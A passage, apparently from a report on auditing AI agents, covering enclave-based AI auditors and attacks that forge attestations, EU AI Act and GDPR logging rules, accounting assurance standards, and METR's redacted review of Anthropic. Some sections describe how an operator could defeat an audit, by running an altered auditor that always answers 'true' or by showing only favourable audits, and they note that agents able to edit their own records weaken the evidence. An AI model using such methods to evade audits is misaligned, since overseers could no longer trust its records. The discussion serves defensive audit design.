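The question limit would also need adjusting. Seven of the 21 audits with the right paper used more than 40 questions across the five properties. The longest used 54, and allowing that many would raise the bound to 108 bits.

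The data owner commits to its files only when the audit starts, so it could remove unfavourable records beforehand. The verifier should check that the files match a root the operator published earlier, although a match cannot show that the original log was true or complete. Imamura warns of a similar problem in software audits, where a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. To prevent this, the verifier should set the questions and the auditor's configuration, and require the operator to disclose every session.

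An ordinary program in the enclave could do many log checks without an AI auditor. For example, it could compare every delivery with the grant log under policy P-7, and it would give the same answer each time. The AI auditor is better kept for questions that require interpretation, such as whether an email disclosed legal advice.

### Weaknesses in enclave hardware

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly defeated enclave protections. In October 2025, a team showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from current Intel and AMD enclaves, including keys that sign attestations. SecurityWeek reports that the same attack undermines attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence of its use outside research and reported that AMD planned no fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as outside what its enclaves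 are designed to stop.

More weaknesses followed in 2026:

- In July, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that an attacker could redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user had checked a genuine enclave. Attestation identified the software but not the machine at the other end.
- In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described an attack that requires control of a server's software and brief physical access. It can expose protected data and make an untrusted program pass attestation.
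- In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered two attacks on AMD enclaves by someone who controls the server. One can also fake attestation reports. AMD planned to send server makers the final fixes in November and December.

For an audit, a forged attestation is worse than a leak, because it could let an operator run an altered auditor that always answers "true". Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral third party host the enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that guarded data centres better resist physical attacks. The November attacks require control of the server, which a cloud company still has, so the verifier has to trust the company not to help the operator cheat.

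An attestation can also lose its value after the audit. Imamura explains that when a manufacturer withdraws trust from a vulnerable version, certificates issued under that version fail and someone must repeat the work on an updated machine. The operator therefore needs to keep the audited files, though a repeated AI audit may give different answers. Manufacturers also discontinue types of secure hardware. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement historique* (2026) reports that Intel will drop SGX, the enclave type Rowstron uses as an example, after its Xeon 7 processors.

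### Comparison with a human auditor

A human auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can read everything and will remember some of it. If the auditor leaks a secret, the operator can sue but cannot make it private again. Trask and colleagues note that even strict contracts may not prevent accidental leaks. An AI auditor in a sound enclave keeps no memory after the audit and can pass very little information to the verifier, so it is the better choice when confidentiality matters most.

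A human auditor is better placed than an AI auditor to notice a problem that nobody asked about, question staff and explain a conclusion. In Agentic Witnessing, the verifier receives a one-word answer to each question, without reasons. A human professional can also be held personally responsible for a judgement. People make mistakes with logs, as Dai and colleagues' human panel did, but a verifier can ask them to justify their conclusions.

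The firm could use both an AI auditor and a human one. The AI auditor would search all the emails for possible disclosures of legal advice, and a human under a confidentiality agreement would read the ones it flagged or could not classify confidently. The human should also read a random sample of the emails the AI auditor cleared, to estimate how many disclosures it missed. With the firm's permission, the human could decrypt the private report and check the AI auditor's reasons against the emails.

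## Record-keeping and privacy law

A firm and a private auditor can agree on how much of an agent's records the auditor will see, but their agreement cannot override legislation, which may require the firm to keep certain logs, delete personal data from them or hand them to an authority in full. In the European Union, the AI Act requires some systems to keep logs and gives authorities access to them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits the personal data those logs may hold and how long the firm may keep it.

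### When the EU duties begin

The AI Act's logging and human oversight duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and they have not started yet. The original Act set the starting date as 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed it. Guides often give the original date, as DEV Community's *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026) did.

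| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of the articles on logging and oversight.

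A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Operators often replace an agent's model or give it a new tool, and the amendment does not specify whether either counts as a significant change. An operator that relies on the exemption should therefore keep a dated record of every such change.

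### When an agent is high-risk

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* reports the European Commission's position that the existing definitions cover them. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems* gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

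Whether an agent is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends. The firm's email agent summarises documents and sends them, so it is probably not high-risk. If the firm bought an agent designed to rank job applicants, that agent would fall under the high-risk category for employment.

The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification on 19 May 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the final version was due by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, but national authorities will probably follow them. Two points in the draft matter for agents:

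- Human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A recruiter who approves every rejection is part of the oversight that the Act requires, not a reason for exemption.
- Agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system. An operator cannot avoid the duties by having one agent sort applications and another rank them.

The Act also exempts some systems in the Annex III areas that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft, the exemption does not apply if a system's output combines with others to materially influence a decision about a person. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons, and authorities can ask to see them.

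The AI Act will therefore not require logging for many agents that send emails or issue refunds. Their operators may still need good records to answer a customer, a court or a privacy regulator.

### Logs and oversight under the Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system. A firm that buys an agent is a deployer, and a firm that builds one for its own use is both provider and deployer.

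Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its day-to-day operation. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not expressly require other high-risk systems to record approvals or the arguments passed to a tool.

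Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs that the provider or deployer controls. The firm controls its harness and gateway logs, but usually not the copies held by the model's provider or by a service that receives the agent's requests. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial-services law requires.

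The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for an audit. If the firm's agent were high-risk, that period would have ended by the end of September for its March 2026 logs. Yet the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act for some systems, has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. An operator could lawfully delete its logs and later have none to defend itself with.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

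Neither article requires a record that anyone exercised oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often rely on an organisational chart. It argues that they need to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Such a record would still not prove that the review was careful, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved.

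### What the Act leaves open

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* also finds that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 does not require hashes, signatures, outside checkpoints or a second record from an independent party. A log could therefore meet the article's general wording and still leave policy P-7 undecidable.

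*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reads the Act as a whole more strictly. It concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Its main advice to providers is to list every external action the agent can take, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list would also help an auditor, because each connected system may hold an independent record.

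Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. The international project ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. DEV Community reported that no ISO standard on the subject was final in May 2026, and in October Zhao and colleagues still described the logging guidance as in preparation. They add that none of the drafts they could read identifies the records needed to settle a particular claim.

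A provider that follows a European harmonised standard can be presumed to comply with the Act, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. An ISO standard alone does not create that presumption. Until such a reference is published, an operator has to decide what to log and be able to justify the choice.

### Two approaches outside the EU

US brokerage firms already have more detailed duties, though regulators did not write them for AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees these firms, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, a new section on generative AI sets out, for the first time, considerations for supervising, testing, monitoring and keeping records of agents that carry out multi-step tasks. The report creates no new rules, so firms must apply the existing ones on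 supervision (FINRA Rules 3110 and 3120) and on books and records (FINRA Rule 4511 and SEC Rule 17a-4).

Rhodes and Kang conclude that a firm must be able to establish whether an agent acted under approved authority, whether refused actions had no effect and whether the records are complete. This is their interpretation, and they are promoting a system designed to produce that evidence. But Rule 17a-4 is stricter than Article 12 about storage. A broker must keep electronic records either in a form nobody can rewrite or erase, or with an audit trail from which it can recreate the original. Brokers must keep many records for three or six years. These requirements protect the integrity of the records but don't ensure that they are complete.

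The Australian proposal would hold people and companies accountable for their agents' tasks for which they would otherwise be responsible. Neely identifies it as Recommendation 22 in the final report of the Parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI, tabled on 24 November 2026. It is not law, and it concerns responsibility rather than the format of records.

Statement 4 of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to provide "end-to-end auditability". Its suggested measures include recording who modified a system, under what authority and why. This resembles an authorisation record, but it covers changes to the system, not the individual emails it sends or payments it makes. The standard also lets agencies turn the capture of inputs and outputs on or off. Turning it off could keep sensitive data out of the log, but would leave less evidence.

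### How the GDPR limits an audit log

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so a log has to comply with both. The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. In the firm's logs, that includes Alvarez's approvals, the reviewers' names and many recipients' addresses, such as a named client's. A shared address like press@example.net may not identify anybody.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires data minimisation, which means that the firm may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. To check P-7, it needs only a narrow record of each email, without the body. Writing down an auditable claim in advance therefore also helps with privacy, because the firm can use the decision rule to justify each field in the log. This is a much stronger justification than the possibility that an auditor might want the field one day.

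The same article requires the firm to delete or anonymise personal data when the purpose no longer requires it. The firm could sensibly delete the agent's full transcript early and keep the narrow record for longer. The AI Act requires a high-risk system's automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, so its operator should decide what goes into them before switching the system on. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default, so the logging software itself should leave out unnecessary fields and restrict access to the rest.

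A firm still needs to keep some records under the minimisation principle. Article 5 also requires the firm to demonstrate that it complies with these principles, and it cannot do that without some evidence of what its agent did with personal data.

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can ask the firm to erase their data. The firm may refuse if the law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. From December 2027, the deployer of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the AI Act will be able to cite the Act's requirement to keep logs for at least six months. The firm's email agent is probably not high-risk, so the firm would need another ground. It could justify keeping the record of tx-23 during a dispute over the leak, but would struggle to justify keeping every email indefinitely in case a dispute arose.

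### When a hash is still personal data

Hashing a field does not usually take it outside the GDPR. The legal test is whether someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. In a 2019 joint paper, the Spanish data protection authority and the European Data Protection Supervisor warned that the input to a hash can be open to guessing. An unsalted hash of a client's email address is therefore normally personal data.

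Whether a salted hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. It is personal data for the firm, which has the address and the salt, but may not be for an auditor who has neither. In draft guidelines of January 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took the strict view that such data is personal even when somebody else holds the information needed to identify the person.

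The EU's Court of Justice took a more flexible view in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions. It held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the organisation that collected the data still had to disclose the recipient to the people the data was about. The firm should likewise mention its auditors in its privacy notice, even if they receive only hashes.

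Deleting the salt or key partly achieves erasure. Once the secret key is gone, nobody can prove or check which information produced the hash. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, the French data protection authority, CNIL, considered this close in effect to erasure, provided that the organisation also deleted the information from its other systems. The EDPB's draft guidelines add that deleting the extra information makes the rest anonymous only if nobody can identify the person from what remains.

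Suppose a client who received tx-19 asks for erasure, and the firm has no ground to refuse. Deleting the salt from the agent's log is not enough if the gateway's log still contains the client's address under the same identifier. The firm also has to deal with backups, and it must tell any auditor who received the address and salt about the erasure unless telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Using a separate salt for each field lets the firm erase one person's data and leave the other entries checkable, whereas deleting a single secret key used for the whole log would make every entry uncheckable.

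An operator also cannot excuse a failure to delete personal data by saying that its log does not allow deletion. In its April 2025 draft guidelines on blockchains, the EDPB rejected technical impossibility as a justification for breaching the GDPR. The same reasoning should apply to public transparency logs, which is another reason to publish only a Merkle root in one.

### When an authority can demand the raw data

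Selective disclosure works with a private auditor because both sides can agree to it. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, however, a provider must give an authority that makes a reasoned request access to the automatic logs under the provider's control. Nothing in the article lets the provider send a redacted copy or a zero-knowledge proof instead.

Other provisions reach further. Article 74 applies the EU's general powers of market surveillance, which include inspections, to deployers as well as providers.

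| Who asks | What it can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| National authority | A high-risk system's automatic logs, from the provider | A reasoned request |
| Market surveillance authority | Documentation and the data used to train and test a high-risk system | Relevance and necessity for its tasks |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | The code is necessary to assess compliance, and other checks have failed or proved insufficient |
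| AI Office | Business records and data in any form, with copies | The system falls within the AI Office's remit |
| Body protecting fundamental rights | Records created or kept under the Act, through the market surveillance authority | Necessity for its mandate |
| Data protection authority | All the personal data it needs for its tasks, under the GDPR | None that depends on the AI Act's risk classes |

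The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. It can order a company to keep data beyond its normal deletion date, explain its AI system or admit inspectors. A company may decline a simple request for information but must comply with a formal decision, or the AI Office can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. These powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group, so a firm that buys its agent from an unrelated company deals with national authorities instead.

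The data protection authority is the regulator most likely to request records about the firm's email agent. Its powers already apply, whether or not the agent is high-risk. If a client complained about tx-23, the authority could require the email, the attachment and the grant log. The firm could not instead supply a proof that some hidden recipient was missing from an approved list.

Partial disclosure can still help in the early stages of an inquiry. An authority that can verify a fact from a few opened fields may decide that it does not need the rest, and the condition on source code expressly favours less intrusive checks. Authorities also have a duty of confidentiality over what they obtain under the AI Act, so giving them a log does not amount to publishing it. But the operator has to be able to open the original records if the authority insists. If it has already deleted some of them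 under the GDPR, it should be able to show when and on what legal ground, or the gap may look like destroyed evidence.

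## What current audit practice accepts as evidence

Regulators can demand an agent's original records, but customers, investors and insurers usually can't. They rely on a report by an accountant or another assessor who has seen some of the records. Accountants wrote the main standards for such reports without AI agents in mind, but most of the rules also apply to them.

### How an assurance engagement works

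ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the international standard for examining claims other than financial statements. Under it, an independent practitioner tests a claim against agreed criteria and gives a conclusion to readers other than the party that made the claim. For example, a client might want a practitioner's report on the firm's claim that its agent's March emails complied with policy P-7.

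Before accepting the work, the practitioner must decide whether the criteria are suitable, which means relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The client must also be able to read them. P-7 and its decision rule would probably pass, but the claim "Our agent is safe" would fail because two competent practitioners could read the same logs and disagree about what "safe" means.

The practitioner must also expect to obtain enough evidence. If the mail gateway kept no log, the practitioner would have to decline the engagement or ask the firm to narrow its claim. The practitioner must be independent too, so someone who designed the gateway's grant check could not report on whether it worked, though the profession's ethics code allows the firm to pay the practitioner.

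ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance, and a reader can easily mistake one for the other.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work on the email claim | Questions to staff and a broad comparison of the delivery and grant logs | Matching deliveries to grants, testing the gateway, and seeking evidence that the delivery log is complete |
| Form of the conclusion | Nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong | In the practitioner's opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects |
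| Chance of missing a serious violation | Considerably higher | Low, but not zero |

If the practitioner finds a material violation, they will qualify the conclusion or, if the problem is widespread, reject the claim altogether. If evidence is missing, as with the lost grant log for tx-31, the practitioner can qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. These options are close to the verdict "undecidable".

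The phrase "in all material respects" makes these conclusions less strict than the verdicts in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, where one email without a grant contradicts the claim for the whole month. A practitioner may judge that one missing grant among thousands would not affect the client's decisions, and give a clean conclusion. That conclusion would be hard to defend when the firm has promised that every email complied and the email without a grant is a possible leak. The client should still ask what threshold the practitioner used.

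### Occurrence and completeness

ISA 315, the international standard on assessing the risk of errors in financial statements, distinguishes *occurrence* from *completeness*, which people often conflate when they call a log accurate. Occurrence means that the recorded transactions took place and concern the company, while completeness means that the company recorded every transaction it should have.

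Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions. For occurrence, they trace entries in the agent's log to the matching deliveries at the gateway. For completeness, they trace deliveries back to log entries, which is half of the two-way reconciliation described earlier. An auditor could confirm a thousand entries from the agent's log without detecting an email that the log omits. A hash chain on that log proves neither property, as the false records in Dai and colleagues' experiment showed.

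ISA 315 also covers cut-off, meaning that each transaction is recorded in the right period. An agent might request a purchase two minutes before midnight on 31 March, and the supplier might date the order 1 April. If the auditor for March uses the supplier's date and the auditor for April uses the agent's, neither will examine the purchase.

The list from which an auditor picks items to test also needs to be complete. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to obtain an inventory of the models a company developed or modified during the period. The auditor then compares it with training logs, model repositories and deployment systems before drawing a sample. An auditor of agents could check a list of agents in the same way, because an agent missing from the list cannot be sampled.

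### Records that reach the auditor through the company

Auditors often receive an outside party's records from the company they are auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees audits of US public companies, added paragraph .10A to its evidence standard, AS 1105, to cover this situation. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) gives cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders as examples of such records.

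Suppose a listed retailer uses an agent to order stock. Suppliers email their shipping documents to a mailbox that the agent manages, and the agent copies the quantities into a spreadsheet for the auditor. The rule has two steps:

1. The auditor finds out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes the company made. Here, the auditor would learn that an agent had retyped the suppliers' figures.
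2. The auditor then tests either the information or the controls over it. Testing the information might mean comparing some rows with copies obtained directly from suppliers. Testing the controls would include checking who can edit the mailbox and the spreadsheet, and whether the agent can.

Under the policy statement, the PCAOB will not object if an auditor skips the second step, separate testing, after concluding that there is no more than a remote possibility that changes have made the information unreliable. An auditor could hardly conclude this about a spreadsheet that an agent fills in and can later edit.

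Redaction also changes a record, so if the retailer blacks out prices before handing over a supplier's document, the auditor has to consider how that affects the evidence. It would help if the supplier had signed a salted hash of each field, because the auditor could then verify that the supplier had signed the visible quantities and that the retailer had hidden fields without altering them. The rule does not mention signatures or hashes, and leaves the choice of test to the auditor.

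Paragraph .10A is mainly about whether the company has modified the information. A separate paragraph requires the auditor to test whether information the company produces itself is accurate and complete, or to test the controls over its accuracy and completeness. That paragraph would cover the retailer's own log of its agent's orders. Both paragraphs apply only to audits under PCAOB standards, so they would not govern a report on the firm's emails, though a practitioner could reasonably follow the same steps.

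### How auditors already keep data confidential

Readers of an audit report rarely see the records behind it. Auditors have several established ways to examine confidential material, and each requires readers to rely on something different.

| Method | What the auditor sees | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Original records on the operator's premises or screens, often without keeping copies | That the operator showed the real system |
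| Sampling | Selected records in full | That the auditor chose them from a complete list |
| Redacted extracts | Part of each record | That the hidden parts would not change the conclusion |
| Third-party confirmation | A reply from a bank, customer or supplier | That the third party checked its records and answered honestly |
| Service-organisation report | Another auditor's findings about a supplier | That the report covers the right system and period |

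An auditor who inspects records on site still has to document the work. According to CalCPA, the professional society for California's accountants, the US standard for private-company audits requires working papers that let an experienced auditor with no earlier connection to the audit understand what the team did and why it reached its conclusions. The papers don't need to include a copy of every document. For tx-19, the auditor could record the email's identifier, the attachment's hash and the result of the comparison, and leave the attachment with the firm.

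In a confirmation, the auditor chooses whom to ask, sends the request and receives the reply directly, because the firm could alter a reply it forwarded. A reply from one recipient about one email is evidence only about that email. To test whether the firm's record of the agent's emails is complete, the auditor can ask the company that hosts the firm's mail how many emails were sent from the agent's account in March. The auditor doesn't need to read the emails to do this.

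SOC 2 is the best-known service-organisation report for technology companies. An independent accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

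A customer reading a SOC 2 report should first check what it covers. It may cover the company's website but not the agent. The company may also have left its model provider out of scope, in which case the report contains no tests of the provider's controls. Some controls work only if customers do their part, for example by closing the accounts of staff who leave. The customer also has to trust the accounting firm's competence, independence and choice of tests, because the firm keeps its working papers to itself.

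### Controls and individual actions

The PCAOB's standards divide an auditor's responses to a risk into tests of controls and *substantive procedures*, which examine the transactions or balances themselves. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains that a procedure's purpose determines its type. An auditor would learn different things about an agent from each type.

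Suppose the firm has now added the grant check to its mail gateway. To test this control, an auditor could try to send an email without a grant, confirm that the gateway blocks it, and find out who could switch the check off during the period. The results would be evidence that the gateway generally stopped emails without grants. To learn whether a particular email had one, the auditor has to find the grant and compare its recipient and attachment hash with the delivery record.

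A clean Type 2 report would therefore be weak evidence about tx-23. The accounting firm might have tested the approval control on a sample that did not include this email, or found a few exceptions and still judged the control effective.

Auditors still need to test controls, partly because agents can take too many actions to review one by one. In the July attack on Hugging Face, an agent took roughly 17,600 actions in five days, according to Brian Kuan, a developer of logging software interviewed in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Someone reading one action a minute would need about twelve days without a break. Kuan adds that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs, so reading all of those would still have missed part of the attack.

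Auditors also test controls to check that records are complete. A sample drawn from a list cannot include entries missing from it, so much of the evidence has to come from how the system captures events. International standards require auditors to test controls where examining transactions alone cannot provide enough evidence, which is often the case with highly automated processing.

An auditor can design one procedure to test both a control and individual actions. For 50 emails that a person approved, the auditor can test the control by checking whether the authorisation server recorded each approval before delivery, and test the individual actions by checking whether each email matched what the person approved. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments require an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose to achieve each of its objectives. Finding all 50 approvals would therefore not be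 enough if nobody had compared the attachments with what the person approved.

### What four schemes ask about agents

Customers who want assurance about an AI product may receive a SOC 2 report, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1, or an assessment based on the Cloud Security Alliance's controls. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

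| Scheme | Agent identity and access | Approvals | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The company authorises users before issuing credentials, and limits their access; the criteria have no separate category for agents | The company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems | The company monitors its systems for anomalies |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation assigns roles and responsibilities for AI | The organisation defines how it develops and uses AI responsibly | The organisation decides when to log events, at least while the system is in use |
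| AIUC-1 | The operator limits what agents can access and which tool calls they can make | Named people answer for changes to the system | The operator logs the agent's activity |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Strong authentication, role-based access and security boundaries for agents | Documented, role-based approval before a model goes into use | The provider logs all activity at its programming interfaces and reviews the logs regularly |

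These approval requirements mostly concern changes to a system rather than its individual actions. A company could document who approved a new version of its agent and still have no record of who approved an email the agent sent. SOC 2 comes closest to covering individual actions if the company includes the optional processing integrity category, which requires processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. A customer whose supplier's agent makes payments should ask the supplier to include that category.

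An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the organisation's management system. The certifier checks that the organisation has processes for identifying risks, assigning responsibilities and correcting problems, and samples evidence that the organisation follows them. Organisations can exclude some of the standard's listed controls if they justify the exclusion, so a customer should ask to see the document that records which ones apply.

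AIUC-1 is the standard most specific to agents and includes regular outside testing of their tool calls. Kuan reports that it now requires tamper-evident logging while the agent runs, which would make it stricter about log integrity than the EU AI Act's logging article. Kuan plans to earn money from a service that stores checkpoints for such logs, so a buyer should confirm the requirement in the current version of the standard.

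The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are for auditors of companies that build models, so a firm that only uses an agent would need the guidelines for its own role. Under the independent-assessment control, auditors should obtain any existing reports, such as SOC 2 Type 2 or ISO/IEC 42001, and confirm that they cover the model's training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. This avoids repeating work, but a reader may then be relying on an assessor who relied on another assessor, and neither may have examined any of an agent's actions.

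### Advice from professional bodies

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, published a newsletter article that argues for evidence from the moment an AI system acts. In its example, an internal assistant correctly answers a question about executive pay, using data that the person asking had no right to see. A log containing the question and the answer would look fine. The article calls this a transcript and lists what an audit trail needs as well:

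- who or what started the request
- which data the system retrieved, filtered or refused, and whether the use was authorised
- which policies, safeguards and access controls were in force
- which model, configuration and data the system was using at that moment

The list is a good specification for authorisation and execution, but it has no entry for a person's later review or acceptance of the answer. The article also does not cover how an auditor would notice a request missing from the trail. The article is one contributor's opinion, not an ISACA standard.

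Most US public companies use an internal control framework from COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations. The framework has five components: the control environment, risk assessment, control activities, information and communication, and monitoring. An auditor using it would ask whether the firm noticed that its gateway let emails through without grants, and who was responsible for fixing it. These questions go beyond any single log entry. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the Center for Audit Quality, recommends a newer guide by Financial Executives International on using AI in financial reporting. The newsletter also suggests asking management where AI may be weakening the separation of duties, for example when one agent both prepares a payment and checks it.

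The Institute of Internal Auditors sets standards for auditors who work inside an organisation. Its Global Internal Audit Standards, in force since January 2025, require relevant, reliable and sufficient information. Information is sufficient if a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the work and reach the same conclusions. An AI auditor that gives different answers to the same question about the same files would have trouble meeting that test. Internal auditors can often read the full log without sending it outside the company, but they are employees, so an outside reader may want someone else to confirm their findings.

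### Whether standards accept proofs and enclave verdicts

No auditing or certification standard appears to expressly accept a zero-knowledge proof, or a verdict from an AI auditor in an enclave, as sufficient evidence. ISAE 3000, ISA 315 and AS 1105 mention neither. When the PCAOB amended AS 1105, it said the changes did not address specific matters relating to technologies such as blockchain or AI.

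Auditing standards don't prohibit zero-knowledge proofs. AS 1105 defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, whatever its form. The evidence has to be relevant, reliable and sufficient. An auditor could therefore use a zero-knowledge proof to check that a refund was within its limit without seeing the amount, as long as other evidence established that the amount in the proof was the amount paid.

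Checking such a proof resembles recalculation, a procedure auditors already use to test a company's arithmetic. But few accountants could judge whether a proof system was sound or whether a programmer had encoded the policy correctly. ISAE 3000 lets a practitioner rely on an outside expert after assessing the expert's competence and objectivity, but the practitioner remains responsible for the conclusion.

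An enclave verdict is harder to accept as audit evidence. According to CalCPA's summary of AICPA guidance, an AI-generated exception report or automated classification is not sufficient evidence on its own. Auditors also have to understand whether a tool calculates an exact result or makes a probabilistic judgement. To rely on a one-word verdict from Agentic Witnessing, a human auditor would therefore need the private report, which contains the reasons.

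Whether auditors adopt these methods may depend on documentation. CalCPA reports that PCAOB inspectors have faulted firms for using AI to find unusual accounting entries without recording how they had calibrated the tool, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. The firms were at fault even if the tool's output was correct. But a PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could demand so much paperwork about AI models that manual sampling becomes easier to defend. The PCAOB's Office of the Chief Auditor is setting up a process for auditors to consult it about novel AI questions, so they could get an answer before relying on an unfamiliar kind of evidence.

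### What METR saw and what its readers saw

Outside reviewers of AI developers can see confidential evidence that their readers don't. METR, a research organisation, assesses developers' claims about risk. Under the approach it set out in October 2026, the developer may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

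On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore lets evaluators see this information and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess.

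The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

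| | What METR saw | What readers received |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics | An estimate of about twice the earlier rate, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |
| Role of AI | Data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and about fifteen interviews | A guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent |
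| Anthropic's August risk report | The public and private versions | METR's view that the public version understated the acceleration |
| Redacted evidence | The evidence itself | A table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reports that the company wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

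*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR received more access than it expected, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR's staff studied records and interviewed employees, but they had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for the scores. Financial auditors similarly depend on records that the company produces, and they have to test those records or the controls over them.

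Access to the private version of Anthropic's risk report let METR check a claim that readers of the public version could not. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

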